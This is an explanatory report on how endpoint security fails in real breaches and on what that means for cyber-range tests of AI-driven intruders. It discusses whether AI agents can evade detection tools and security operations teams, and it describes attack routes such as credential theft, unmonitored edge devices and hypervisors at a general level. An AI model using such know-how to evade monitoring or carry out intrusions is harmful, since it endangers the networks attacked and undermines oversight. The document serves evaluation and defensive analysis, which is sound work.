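# Missing, disabled and detect-only security tools in real breaches, and what they mean for tests of AI intruders

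## How endpoint security stops an intruder, and what has to be in place

Endpoint security protects the individual computers, or endpoints, on an organisation's network. An endpoint can be a laptop, a server or a virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs inside a physical one). Organisations usually install a small security program, called an agent, on every endpoint. The agent runs in the background, records what other programs do and sends the records to a central server. In this report, "agent" alone means this security program, and "AI agent" means an AI system that acts by itself.

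Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software is the most important type of product here. Its agents record activity on endpoints, raise alerts, and can block programs or isolate machines. Antivirus software is older and narrower. *Endpoint Detection and Response (EDR)*, an encyclopedia entry by the security company Kaspersky, describes antivirus as protection against common, mass threats and EDR as protection against targeted and complex attacks, and adds that EDR cannot fully replace antivirus. Many vendors sell the two together.

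Governments treat EDR as a basic defence. *Improving Detection of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities and Incidents on Federal Government Systems* (Young, 2021), a memorandum from the White House budget office, told US federal agencies how to carry out a presidential order to adopt EDR. It gave agencies 120 days to look for gaps in the EDR they already had. It also required them to gather data from as many endpoints as possible and to make sure the tool had money and staff. These instructions imply that an agency can own EDR and still have unprotected machines, or alerts that nobody is there to read.

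### One suspicious program, from start to finish

Suppose an accounts clerk opens an email attachment that looks like an invoice. The document starts PowerShell, a command tool that comes with Windows. PowerShell downloads a program named update.exe, which begins to read the part of the laptop's memory where Windows keeps login credentials. An intruder could use those credentials to log in to other machines as someone else.

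The agent on the laptop records these events as they happen, noting that the document started PowerShell, that PowerShell contacted an outside address, and that update.exe opened the memory of the Windows login process. According to Kaspersky, an EDR agent monitors running processes, user actions and network communications, and sends this data to a server in the customer's building or in the cloud. Such records, from agents and from other devices on the network, are called telemetry.

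Software then compares the telemetry with detection rules. Some rules are signatures, which match files the vendor already knows to be malicious. If the intruder built update.exe that morning, no signature for it exists. Other rules describe behaviour, and these can still match, because few legitimate programs have any reason to read the login process's memory. *Getting Started with Ransomware Prevention*, a setup guide from the security vendor Rapid7, describes a product that uses both kinds. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) reports that leading commercial EDR products have moved from customer-configured rule sets to systems in which the vendor's own AI components work alongside the customer's policies and increasingly replace them.

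After a match, what happens to update.exe depends on a policy, a setting chosen in advance by the customer or left at the vendor's default. In blocking mode, the tool stops whatever it classifies as malicious without waiting for a person. In detect-only mode, it raises an alert but lets the program keep running. Vendors also call this "monitor", "passive" or "audit" mode.

Turning on blocking can take more than one setting. Rapid7's product starts in a mode called Detection Only, which applies to the whole organisation. If an administrator sets a group of laptops to "Block", the product ignores that choice until someone changes the organisation-wide mode to Active Prevention. The guide recommends that customers first read the alerts, then write exclusions (exceptions for harmless programs that trigger the rules), and only then turn blocking on. The delay makes sense because a tool that shuts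 down legitimate software, such as a payroll program, also causes damage.

Microsoft's documentation describes another way a working tool can end up not blocking. If a customer runs another company's anti-malware product on a machine that also reports to Microsoft's EDR service, Microsoft Defender Antivirus goes into passive mode. Defender then stops scanning in real time, because the other product is expected to do that. A separate option, "EDR in block mode", works like passive mode but also blocks and remediates what the EDR detects. The customer has to turn this option on, and the security team sees a recommendation to do so if it is off.

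Whether or not the tool blocked update.exe, it sends a record of the event to a console, the screen on which the security staff work. In larger organisations, the record often passes through a SIEM (security information and event management) system. *To SOC or not to SOC*, a post by David S, a security architect at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that a SIEM takes in logs from many sources, correlates them, checks them against rules and puts out alerts for people to sort.

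Those people form the security operations centre, or SOC. UKAuthority's *NCSC updates guidance on security operations centres* describes its role as limiting the damage from attacks that have already got past the organisation's other controls. An organisation that cannot staff a SOC may pay for managed detection and response (MDR), a service in which an outside firm watches the customer's alerts and responds to them. But David S warns that outside analysts may know less about the customer's systems and respond less promptly than an internal team.

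In the example, an analyst opens the alert, traces the chain back from update.exe to PowerShell to the invoice, and concludes that this is an attack. The analyst isolates the laptop, which cuts it off from other machines while the agent keeps its own link to the server. The analyst then does the slower work of changing the clerk's password and searching the telemetry for update.exe on other endpoints. If the search finds it, the organisation has a breach and begins incident response, the investigation and clean-up that organisations often hire a specialist firm to do. The investigators will try to establish, among other things, the dwell time, which is the time between the intruder's entry and detection.

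A person can still respond to an intruder when the software cannot block. Red Canary's *Response Actions With MDE Endpoint In Passive Mode*, a support note from an MDR provider, covers machines where Microsoft's antivirus is passive. An administrator can add a file to the console's block list, but the entry has no effect. The administrator can still isolate the machine or open a live session on it to investigate, so its defence depends on whether somebody is at the console.

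### The six conditions

For this sequence to end with the intruder outside, six things have to be true of the machine under attack.

1. *The machine has an agent.* The failure is a missing agent: the laptop sends no records, and there is nothing on it to block with. The share of an organisation's machines that run a working agent is its coverage.
2. *The agent is running.* The failure is a disabled agent. An intruder with enough authority on a machine can try to stop the agent's service, alter its files or uninstall it. Tamper protection is a feature meant to prevent all of these, and in Rapid7's product it is something the customer chooses to enable.
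3. *The agent records the activity.* The failure is a gap in telemetry. The activity may be of a kind that the agent does not collect, or an administrator may have written an exclusion that stops the agent from monitoring that program at all.
4. *A rule recognises the activity.* The failure is a missed detection: the evidence reaches the server and looks like ordinary work.
5. *The policy allows blocking.* The failure is a tool in detect-only mode, which raises an alert about update.exe while update.exe carries on.
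6. *Where nothing blocks the activity, someone reads the alert and acts in time.* The failure is an unanswered alert, or one that an analyst answers after the intruder has moved to another machine.

For endpoint security to stop an intruder, the tool must be installed and running, and it must record the intruder's activity and recognise it as malicious. If any of these four conditions fails, the defence fails. If all four hold, then in principle it is enough either for the tool to block the activity or for defenders to respond in time.

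In practice the substitution is only partial, because blocking stops a program but doesn't remove the intruder. Someone who loses update.exe but still has the clerk's password can log in again and try something that no rule matches, or that matches a rule the customer considers too uncertain to block on. Blocking therefore only delays the intruder, and a person has to use that time to find out how the intruder got in, so a strong defence needs the sixth condition even when the fifth holds.

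The failures also differ in how easily the organisation notices them. Detect-only mode and unanswered alerts leave records on the console. A machine with a missing or disabled agent raises no alerts, so it looks the same as a healthy laptop on a quiet day. David S makes the same point about logging, which is useless if it stops and nobody notices. He recommends injecting a marker into the logs at intervals and raising an alarm when it fails to arrive. The equivalent for agents is to compare the machines that report in with a list of all the organisation's machines, which assumes that list is accurate.

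Four conditions matter most in the rest of this report: installation, running, blocking and response. They depend mainly on what the customer has done with the product, while recording and recognition depend largely on the product's quality and the intruder's skill at disguise. Two companies can buy the same EDR from the same vendor and end up with different defensive postures. An organisation's posture is the state of its tools at a given time, meaning their coverage, settings and tamper protection, and how quickly people handle alerts. The evidence on how often each condition fails in real breaches varies a good deal in quality.

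### Cyber ranges and AI systems

A cyber range is a test network where people can run and measure attacks without harming real systems. Large numbers of trainees have used ranges for years. AI developers and government institutes now use them to find out how much of an intrusion an AI system can carry out by itself.

Early tests used simpler capture-the-flag tasks, in which an AI agent connects to a vulnerable server and has to find a string of text hidden on it. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the testing programme of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Ghanem (2025) says these tasks are attractive because a program can grade them by checking whether the string is right. But he says they mostly use Linux servers, while company networks run Windows too, and every machine can usually reach every other, so there is little to explore. They also very rarely include good defensive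 monitoring, although he says that whether an agent can avoid getting caught is probably the first thing he would want to check.

Ranges fix some of this. AISI runs many virtual machines on one powerful server, with different operating systems and with firewalls between parts of the network. The AI agent has to find its way from machine to machine, carry what it learns in one place to another, and recover from dead ends. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, a report on an Anthropic model, explains that AISI turned to ranges because capture-the-flag tasks test skills in isolation, while a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* uses ranges that simulate a corporate network and an industrial control system.

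In the Google DeepMind paper *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues argue that evaluators should examine the whole attack chain, partly so that defenders can see which defences to prioritise. Ghanem adds that defenders can learn from a range's logs what an AI agent's activity looks like on a network. He also says that testers must deploy defensive tools "in a realistic way" to measure whether the agent sets off the monitors.

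"Realistic" in that sentence can mean that each component is real or that the whole setup is common in practice. A tester could install a commercial EDR product, put an agent on every machine, turn on blocking and have an analyst answer each alert within minutes. That setup would be realistic in the first sense but might still be rare outside the laboratory.

In this report, a fully configured range is one where every machine has a working agent, blocking is on, and someone reads and acts on every alert. This is a reference point, and existing ranges can fall well short of it. AISI's harder range, Zero Energy, had automated endpoint protection but no SOC, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI has said it will build ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response, which would bring them closer to a fully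 configured range.

### Does a complete defence give too low an estimate?

A test on a range measures how often an AI-driven intruder (an AI system that chooses and carries out most of the steps in an attack) succeeds against one particular network. Governments and companies want to know how often it would succeed against real networks. If real tools often fail one of the six conditions, a range where every tool meets all six may underestimate that rate.

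A little notation shows what the answer depends on. Let $s$ stand for a defensive posture, $w_s$ for the share of real organisations in that posture, and $p_s$ for the chance that the intruder succeeds against it. Then the chance of success against an organisation picked at random is

$$p_{\text{real}} = \sum_s w_s \, p_s .$$

A fully configured range measures only one of these terms, $p_{\text{full}}$. Removing a defence should rarely make an intruder's work harder, so if the range otherwise resembles real networks, $p_{\text{real}}$ will be at least as large as $p_{\text{full}}$. How much larger is an open question. The difference is small if nearly every organisation is close to fully configured, or if the gaps make no difference to the intruder. The latter can happen when an AI system fails even without EDR because it cannot find its way around a network, or when it can defeat the complete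 defence every time.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the network in AISI's latest test may be more secure than many live ones. He also said the test gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team. AISI adds, in a passage quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, that a real attacker must also get into the network and "avoid or outpace" detection and the people who respond. A test range can have stricter settings than a typical live network but nobody monitoring it. The stricter settings would make its success rate understate how often attacks would succeed on a live network, while the lack of monitoring would make it overstate this.

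Separating the errors requires both the weights $w_s$ and the probabilities $p_s$. Breach investigations mainly help estimate the weights, though they cover only organisations that an intruder has already entered. Experiments on cyber ranges help estimate the probabilities if the testers vary the posture and keep the rest of the network the same.

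## What breach investigations can and cannot show

Most published figures on how often endpoint security fails come from companies that investigate breaches. Several of them publish yearly percentages based on what they found in their clients' networks. Using these percentages to estimate the weights $w_s$, the share of organisations in each defensive posture, requires knowing whose networks the investigators saw and what they counted.

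### Who investigates, and for whom

Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), the security vendor's latest Active Adversary Report, covers 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025. Sophos coded its investigations in 52 fields and asked the lead investigators about anything unclear. It then excluded cases that stayed unclear or might have exposed a customer.

About 69% of these cases came from MDR customers, whose alerts Sophos was already watching, and 31% came from incident response clients, who typically call once something has gone wrong. The organizations are mostly small, with 84% having fewer than 1,000 employees and more than half having 250 or fewer.

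The median dwell time was two days in the MDR cases and five in the incident response cases, so a larger share of MDR cases in this mix would make detection look faster even if it had not improved in either group. Changes in what Sophos sells can also affect the data. Attempts at business email compromise, in which a criminal uses a hijacked email account for fraud, rose fourfold in the data. Sophos suspects this is because customers can now hire its investigators by the hour, which made small enquiries affordable.

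Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, based *M-Trends 2026* (2026) on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. That total doesn't show how many cases there were, because one long espionage case can take as many hours as dozens of small ones. Technology companies made up 17% of Mandiant's investigations and financial firms 14.6%, whereas manufacturing is the largest group at Sophos. Mandiant also investigates many espionage cases. A summary by Kutscher (2026), the head of Mandiant's consulting business, gives a median dwell time of 122 days for espionage and 14 days overall, compared with an overall median of three days at Sophos. Differences in clients and attackers probably explain much of that gap.

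The third large caseload belongs to Unit 42, the incident response arm of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks. Its *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) covers more than 750 major incidents, mostly at large organisations. The company says each incident escalated until the client's security operations centre (SOC) "called for backup". These clients therefore had a SOC, which many of Sophos' small clients probably lack.

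Regulators and public inquiries examine one named organisation at a time, and they can publish details that a vendor has to remove to protect its customer, such as which server lacked a security agent or when an alert appeared. But they choose cases because the harm was large or someone may have broken the law, so their findings explain how a failure happened without showing how common it is.

A regulator's complaint is one party's allegation, so it deserves less weight than a final decision or an inquiry's report. In October 2023, for example, the US Securities and Exchange Commission accused the software company SolarWinds and its security chief of overstating the company's security practices. In November 2025, according to The Hacker News, the regulator joined them in asking the court to dismiss the case.

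### Attacks that never become cases

Companies don't usually hire an investigator when their defences stop an attack early, for example when a security agent blocks a malicious file on a laptop and an analyst changes the user's password the same morning. Investigators' caseloads therefore contain few of these attacks and can't show how often blocking works. Sophos' MDR cases are a partial exception, because analysts interrupted the attack in some of them.

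The notation from the previous section shows what this selection does. Let $p_s$ here be the chance that an organisation in posture $s$ suffers a breach in a given year. Then the share of all breaches that happen in that posture is

$$v_s = \frac{w_s \, p_s}{p_{\text{real}}} .$$

Weak security postures are more common among breaches than among organisations as a whole, so even an investigator who reports $v_s$ accurately will overstate how common they are.

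Cyber insurance may skew investigators' cases in the opposite direction. Insurers increasingly refuse customers who lack basic tools such as EDR, so the clients they refer to investigators may be better equipped than the average victim. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) describes how these referrals work in the US. An insured company calls its insurer's hotline, and the operator, typically a law firm, recommends an investigation firm from a list the insurer has approved. Of 24 insurers checked in 2022, 15 listed Unit 42 and 10 listed Mandiant.

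The investigators also sell security products and services. Sophos, which sells monitoring, concludes that monitoring a network in advance gives better outcomes than investigating afterwards. Palo Alto Networks advises readers to combine their telemetry and automate their response, and it sells products that do this. Woods and colleagues found that many response firms install an endpoint detection product to investigate a breach, and that victims often pay to keep it. Some firms earn a fee from the product's vendor when a victim keeps it.

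The incentive is more likely to affect which findings investigators look for and how they group them than to make the counts false. Some vendors are open about the limits of their data. For example, TrendAI's *2026 Cyber Risk Report* (2026) warns that its figures come from its own customers, who are not a representative sample, and that its explanations are not causal findings.

### Categories that do not match

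Sophos attributes 16% of its cases to the exploitation of software vulnerabilities, while Mandiant attributes 32%. The two firms have different clients, and they also count cases differently. Mandiant counts only investigations in which it identified how the intruder got in. Sophos includes cases where the intruder used a stolen password of unknown origin, and puts them in a general group, "compromised credentials", which accounts for 42% of its root causes. Leaving out poorly understood cases raises the percentages for all other causes, so part of the gap between the two firms' figures may come from how they count.

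Broad categories are another problem. The most quotable finding in Unit 42's report is that preventable gaps "materially enabled" more than 90% of breaches. In one passage, Palo Alto Networks lists these gaps as limited visibility, inconsistently applied controls and excessive trust in user identities. In another, the 90% refers to "misconfigurations or lapses in security coverage".

A company with the defences of a fully configured range would still count towards the 90% figure if one administrator's account had more privileges than it needed. Unit 42 found that 99% of users, roles and services in the cloud accounts it examined had excess privileges. Identity weaknesses played a material role in almost 90% of its investigations, so they alone could account for nearly all of the 90% figure. The figure therefore doesn't show whether missing security agents mattered in most of these cases or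 in very few.

### The missing base rate

Even a narrow, well-defined count of breaches can't show on its own whether unprotected machines make a breach more likely. Suppose 29% of breached networks have such machines, which is about the share Sophos found. We would also need the base rate, which is the share of all networks that have them. The base rates used here are invented.

Among networks with a breach, 29 have unprotected machines for every 71 that don't, which gives odds of about 0.41. If 25% of all networks have such machines, the odds among all networks are 25 to 75, or 0.33. Dividing 0.41 by 0.33 gives an odds ratio of about 1.2. If only 10% of all networks have them, the odds are 10 to 90, or 0.11, and the ratio is about 3.7. For any base rate $b$,

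$$R = \frac{0.29/0.71}{b/(1-b)} .$$

Because $b$ is a share of all networks, $R$ also equals the chance of a breach in a network with unprotected machines divided by the chance in a network without them.

| Invented base rate $b$ | Odds among all networks | Ratio $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 3.7 |
| 25% | 0.33 | 1.2 |
| 29% | 0.41 | 1.0 |
| 40% | 0.67 | 0.6 |

The same 29% is compatible with the gap being a serious danger, having no effect, or even appearing beneficial. It is a good estimate of the share of organisations with unprotected machines only if $R$ is 1, meaning that the gap has no effect. If the gap does help intruders, fewer than 29% of organisations have it, and the more it helps, the lower that share must be.

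This limits how wrong a test can be if it leaves out one gap. If 10% of networks have unprotected machines, the breach rate across all networks is about 1.27 times the rate in networks without them. If 25% do, it is about 1.06 times. For a base rate $b$, the ratio is $(1-b)/0.71$, which is at most about 1.4. This ceiling assumes that the 29% is right for all breaches and that networks with and without the gap are otherwise alike. It is also based on the intruders of 2025, and an AI-driven intruder might gain more or less from the same gap. Leaving out several gaps could have a larger effect.

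### Studies with a comparison group

Unlike incident response firms, insurers have records of customers who did not suffer a breach. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, published in 2023 by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, paired security questionnaires with claims from November 2020 to November 2021 and compared organisations that answered "no" to each question with those that answered "yes". Organisations that reported having no advanced endpoint security, an older type of tool related to EDR, were 2.23 times as likely to have a claim as those that reported having it. The ratio was 2.19 for a SOC or outsourced monitoring service that met certain minimum standards.

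Marsh McLennan also supplies a real base rate, since 82% of organisations said that they had advanced endpoint security. Putting the two numbers together, roughly a third of the organisations with a claim would have lacked the tool:

$$\frac{0.18 \times 2.23}{0.18 \times 2.23 + 0.82} \approx 0.33 .$$

The other two-thirds would have had the tool, even though it was associated with a much lower risk. This helps interpret a figure from another insurer, At-Bay. Its report, *The 2026 InsurSec Report* (2026), draws on more than 100,000 policy years (a policy year is one policy in force for one year). At-Bay announced that 60% of the victims of Akira, a ransomware group, had a leading EDR product, and concluded that endpoint security isn't enough.

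Owning a leading EDR product didn't prevent the attacks on 60% of Akira's victims, but we can't tell whether EDR lowered their risk without knowing how many comparable customers had one. If 80% did, EDR would look protective, because Akira's victims had it less often than others. If 40% did, EDR would look harmful. At-Bay also has a financial interest, because it sells an MDR service. In At-Bay (2025), an announcement of the previous year's rankings, the insurer called MDR the most effective control against ransomware.

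A comparison group doesn't remove every problem. Marsh McLennan analysed each control separately, so the ratio for endpoint security also includes the effect of other things its buyers tend to do well. The largest ratio in the study, 5.58, was for automated hardening (tools that keep secure settings in force), but 96% of organisations had these tools, so the figure compares nearly everyone with an unusual 4%. The ratio for multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) on administrators' accounts was 0.85, which, taken literally, would mean that the extra check made claims more likely.

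Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, reviewed 18 studies of security controls, eleven from industry and seven from universities, and extracted 128 variables. They give an example of how simple comparisons can mislead. In one of the studies, 69% of ransomware victims with multifactor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. Multifactor authentication can't restore encrypted files, so the difference is probably because organisations that use it are better run in other ways and have better means of recovery.

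An organisation's size can also distort a comparison. Woods and Seymour cite a study in which revenue was the most important predictor of claims. A large company has more machines to leave unprotected and more to attract criminals, so unprotected machines could be more common at breached companies even if they played no part in the breaches.

The review also explains why good evidence on endpoint tools is scarce. Researchers can scan an organisation's network from outside, which gives reliable data about its web and mail servers but not about whether a laptop has an agent. They can also send a questionnaire, which covers the whole organisation but depends on honest and informed answers. The insurer Coalition reported an effect of 3.69 for software that its maker no longer supports, and found that customers with one unresolved critical vulnerability were 33% more likely to file a claim. Neither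 result measures endpoint protection. Both reviewers had positions at Coalition, although their main conclusions also rest on other companies' data.

Those conclusions support reducing what an intruder can reach and installing updates quickly. Woods and Seymour also judge that how an organisation implements a control matters more than whether it has the control at all. A later study by the same broker gives some support to this view. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports that the share of organisations with EDR had risen to 91%, so having it no longer distinguished them much.

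Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that each 25% increase in EDR deployment across workstations and laptops was associated with a further 10% drop in the likelihood of a breach. If these reductions compound, an organisation that goes from covering a quarter of its machines to covering all of them would be about 27% less likely to be breached. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) notes that the researchers also found fewer breaches among organisations that used blocking mode. A steady drop in breaches as coverage rises is better evidence that EDR helps than a single comparison of organisations with and without it, but organisations that finish installing their agents may also be more thorough about the rest of their security.

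Some studies of insurance claims lack the right comparison group. *Quantifying ROI*, a survey that Sophos commissioned, covers 282 claims at 232 organisations and groups the organisations by the kind of endpoint protection or MDR they used. Because every organisation in it made a claim, the survey can show how the cost of attacks differed, but not which products prevented attacks.

### Evidence that nobody keeps

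Even within a case, investigators may not be able to tell what the security tools did. Missing logs were the second most common finding in Sophos' "other" category, which covers everything except the attackers' tools and the Windows programs they misused. The most common cause was that logs were unavailable, but problems with retention (how long a system keeps its records) doubled in a year. Sophos attributes much of the rise to firewalls that keep logs for seven days by default, and in some cases for 24 hours.

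Even logs kept for months may not cover the start of a breach. Kutscher describes intruders who used a hidden program called BRICKSTORM to stay in networks for nearly 400 days. By then, an organisation that deletes its logs after 90 days has no record of how they got in. Some of them worked from routers and similar equipment, which can't run ordinary security agents.

Sophos sets aside cases when its investigators can't settle the facts, and these cases are unlikely to be a random sample. Machines with missing or disabled security agents send no telemetry, so the networks with the weakest defences may produce the least clear cases. If so, excluding those cases would make missing and disabled agents look rarer than they are, though nobody can tell by how much.

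Lawyers keep other evidence from being written down. US courts can make a company hand over its documents to people who sue it, but legal privilege protects some communications with its lawyers. A lawyer will often hire the investigators on the breached company's behalf so that their findings count as part of the legal advice. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) links lawyers' dominant role in breach response partly to this promise of confidentiality.

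To see how this affects investigations, Woods and colleagues conducted 69 interviews, including 28 with lawyers, 20 with incident responders and 16 with people in insurance. Most of the lawyers discouraged formal reports or written recommendations, because a sentence such as "install agents on the remaining servers" could later help someone argue that the company had been negligent. One lawyer said that about three-quarters of cases used to end with a written report, but that at most a quarter did after a court ruling about a breach at the bank Capital One. An incident responder said that formal reports were requested in under 5% of cases. Another interviewee recalled a long dispute over whether a report could state that "the server was vulnerable".

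Vendors can still compile statistics from their own case records, but outsiders seldom have a forensic report to check them against. Insurers rarely have one either, and one of the largest in the US sees a report in fewer than 5% of its claims. It knows what a customer wrote on a questionnaire before the breach, but often not whether the security agent was running or set to block when the breach happened. One regulator told the researchers that they ask for a report half-heartedly, if at all, because usually nobody has written one.

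The interviews cover American practice, and the researchers had only anecdotal evidence that lawyers are less central elsewhere. They recruited partly through contacts and advertisements, and they can't say how many people declined. Because few people blame their own profession, the researchers didn't trust interviewees to judge how much this secrecy harms security, and they present the interviewees' views on it as opinions.

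## Machines with no agent

A machine without an agent does not meet the first of the six conditions. An intruder on it sets off no endpoint alert there, however good the organisation's EDR product and SOC are.

Some of these machines could run an agent but don't, such as a laptop that the IT department forgot. The department can fix this by installing the software. Others, such as most security cameras, can't run an agent at all, so the department has to defend them from outside, by limiting what they can connect to and watching their traffic.

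### How the gaps arise

Suppose a manufacturer buys 1,000 EDR licences and tells its IT department to put an agent on every computer. The department works from a list of the machines the company owns. A test server that a developer set up three years ago isn't on the list, so nobody installs an agent on it. The installation fails on 20 laptops, and nobody goes back to check. The server behind the factory's stock system runs a version of Windows that the EDR vendor no longer supports.

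Then the company buys a competitor with 300 computers and links the two networks within a month so that staff can share files, but it has no budget for 300 more licences until the following year. An engineering contractor connects every day from his own laptop, on which the company has no right to install software. The buildings also contain printers, door readers and cameras for which the vendor makes no agent.

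| Why there is no agent | Could one run? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The machine isn't in the inventory | Usually | Search the network for unlisted machines, then install |
| The installation failed | Yes | Compare the machines that report in with the inventory |
| There are too few licences | Yes | Buy more, and cover the most important machines first |
| The machine came with an acquired company | Usually | Keep the networks apart until the agents are in place |
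| It belongs to a contractor | Usually, if the owner agrees | Require an agent by contract, or lend a company laptop |
| Its operating system is too old | Sometimes | Replace the machine or isolate it |
| It is a camera, firewall or similar device | Rarely | Restrict and monitor its connections |

Intruders exploit the links between companies. *Ransomware Under Pressure* (Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues, 2026) analysed the ransomware attacks that Mandiant investigated in 2025. In several, the intruder reached the victim through a subsidiary's network. In another, the intruder used a supplier's VPN (virtual private network, an encrypted connection for people working from outside) to reach an industrial system. The subsidiaries and the supplier may well have had agents on their machines, so these cases don't show that the intruders got in because agents were missing.

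Old machines are a growing part of the problem. Sophos found that attacks involved three times as many end-of-life systems (those whose maker no longer issues security updates) as a year earlier. Sophos doesn't publish the counts, so the earlier one could have been very small, and some of those systems may have had an agent. But among the Windows servers whose version its investigators could identify, 13% were already past end of life and another 27% soon would be.

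### What the Sophos figure counts

Sophos recorded unprotected systems in 194 of the 661 cases (29.35%) in its latest report. This was the third most common finding in the report's "other" category, after missing or badly configured multifactor authentication and missing logs.

The percentage is a share of cases, so we can't use it to work out what fraction of machines lack an agent, even among breached companies. If two breached companies have 300 machines each, one with a single laptop that lacks an agent and the other with 150 machines that do, each company adds one case to the 194.

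Sophos doesn't define "unprotected". It probably means a machine with no working security software, but it might include one with an expired product. The count also doesn't show whether the intruder used the unprotected system. A company whose attacker logged in with a stolen password and worked entirely on protected servers could still be among the 194 because it had an idle, unprotected laptop.

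The figure could be too low for breached organisations in general. Most of the cases came from MDR customers, who probably have fewer gaps than other victims. Investigators also spend most of their time on the machines the intruder touched, so they may never learn about a forgotten server elsewhere on the network, and larger networks are more likely to contain one.

We also can't tell whether coverage is improving. Sophos compares the multifactor figure with the previous year's (it fell from 64% to 59%) but gives no earlier figure for unprotected systems. It also doesn't break down the 29.35% by cause. Sophos says most systems overall can be protected, which suggests that many of the gaps were avoidable, but the systems still unprotected could include a much higher proportion of difficult cases because the easy ones already have agents.

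Another firm, the breach-investigation consultancy S-RM, reports in *Camera off* (2025) that victims had EDR "to some extent" in 40% of the incidents it handled in 2024. In the other 60%, victims apparently had no EDR on any machine. Where EDR was present, intruders took advantage of limited coverage, a lack of active monitoring or misconfiguration. S-RM doesn't say how often each of these occurred.

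It is tempting to set the 40% beside the insurance broker Marsh's finding that 91% of organisations have EDR. If both described the same population, an organisation without EDR would be about 15 times as likely to be breached as one with it:

$$\frac{0.60/0.40}{0.09/0.91} \approx 15 .$$

That is implausibly large. Marsh McLennan's own comparison, which used a single population, gave a ratio of 2.23 for lacking an older type of endpoint tool. The likelier explanation is that S-RM's clients are a different group from the organisations that fill in an insurance broker's questionnaire.

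### Microsoft's figures on unmanaged devices

Microsoft (2024) gave a much higher figure, now two years old, in the summary of its yearly Digital Defense Report. It stated that over 90% of the ransomware attacks that reached the ransom stage had used unmanaged devices, either to get in or for remote encryption, where ransomware running on one machine scrambles files stored on another.

An unmanaged device, such as an employee's own laptop, isn't controlled through the IT department's management software. It usually lacks the organisation's agent, though it may have its own antivirus. A managed server may also have no EDR.

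The 90% figure also excludes attacks that failed before the ransom stage. Microsoft reported that attacks reaching encryption fell threefold over two years, and it credited automatic disruption, in which its software cuts off an attack without waiting for a person. If such software protects managed machines well, most of the attacks that still succeed will involve unmanaged ones, even if intruders have no preference for them.

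This effect can be strong. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 ransomware attacks use only managed machines and another 100 use at least one unmanaged machine. Defences stop 95 attacks in the first group and 50 in the second. Of the 55 attacks that succeed, 50 (91%) used an unmanaged machine, although only half of all the attacks did. The 90% figure is therefore consistent with unmanaged devices making success much more likely, but it doesn't show that nine in ten intruders look for them.

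In an earlier edition, from 2023, Microsoft's *The State of Cybercrime* reported that an average of 60% of human-operated ransomware attacks (those in which a person directs the intrusion) used remote encryption. This figure can't be combined with the 90% figure to show a trend, because it covers a different set of attacks and because an intruder can also carry out remote encryption from a managed machine if the agent there doesn't stop it.

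The ransomware pages of Microsoft (2025) give no share for unmanaged devices. They report that attacks reaching encryption grew by 102% in 2023–2024 and by 7% the following year, which makes the threefold fall in the 2024 summary harder to interpret. Total encounters with ransomware were rising quickly, so the fall might describe the share of attacks that reached encryption, and the growth might describe their number.

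The online summary of the latest edition, Microsoft (2026), does not update the 90% figure either, but it names attacks on edge devices as one of the most significant threats of the coming year. These devices, such as firewalls and VPN gateways, sit between an organisation's network and the internet, and they seldom run an ordinary EDR agent.

### Equipment that cannot run an agent

In a third of the ransomware incidents that Sadayappan and colleagues analysed, Mandiant confirmed or suspected that the intruder got in by exploiting a software vulnerability. Most of those intruders exploited common VPN products and firewalls. So in more than a sixth of all the incidents, the probable entry point was a type of device that usually has no agent. An EDR product could detect such an intruder only when they moved from the device to a computer.

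Some exploited systems at the edge of a network can run an agent. Across all its investigations in 2025, including those without ransomware, Mandiant found that intruders most often exploited flaws in business applications on web servers, including Microsoft SharePoint. SharePoint runs on Windows Server, which can also run an agent. Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026) reports that exploits against public-facing applications started 24% of the intrusions Microsoft's responders investigated between July 2025 and June 2026, up from 15% a year earlier. These percentages don't show how many of the exploited machines were unable to run an agent.

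An intruder can also stay on such equipment for a long time. BRICKSTORM, the hidden program that Kutscher described, is a backdoor, which lets an intruder return at will. Its users stayed hidden for nearly 400 days, and it probably helped that routers and similar equipment have no agents. The users' skill may also have helped, since a group that can write a backdoor for network equipment is probably good at hiding elsewhere too.

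Virtualisation creates a similar gap on a more valuable target. Many organisations run dozens of virtual servers on one physical computer. The software that hosts them is called a hypervisor, and VMware's ESXi is a common one. Each virtual server can have its own agent, but the hypervisor usually can't run the same product. It stores each virtual server as a set of large files, so an intruder who controls it can make all of those servers unusable at once, which also stops the agents inside them.

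Sadayappan and colleagues report that intruders targeted virtualisation infrastructure in about 43% of the ransomware intrusions Mandiant responded to in 2025, up from 29% in 2024. In several cases the intruders changed the administrator passwords on ESXi machines. The researchers also saw twice as many ransomware families that could run on both Windows and Linux as in 2024.

The 43% covers a sample of Mandiant's own clients and leaves out extortion that involved only stolen data. An intruder who targets a hypervisor doesn't always manage to encrypt what it hosts, so the rate of successful attacks may be lower. Mandiant also believes that ransomware groups now try to prevent recovery by attacking backups, login services and virtualisation management, which would make a hypervisor a good target even if it ran an agent. Still, Microsoft reports that one ransomware group, Octo Tempest, focuses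 on ESXi servers and that its attacks there often cause severe damage.

### The Akira attack through a webcam

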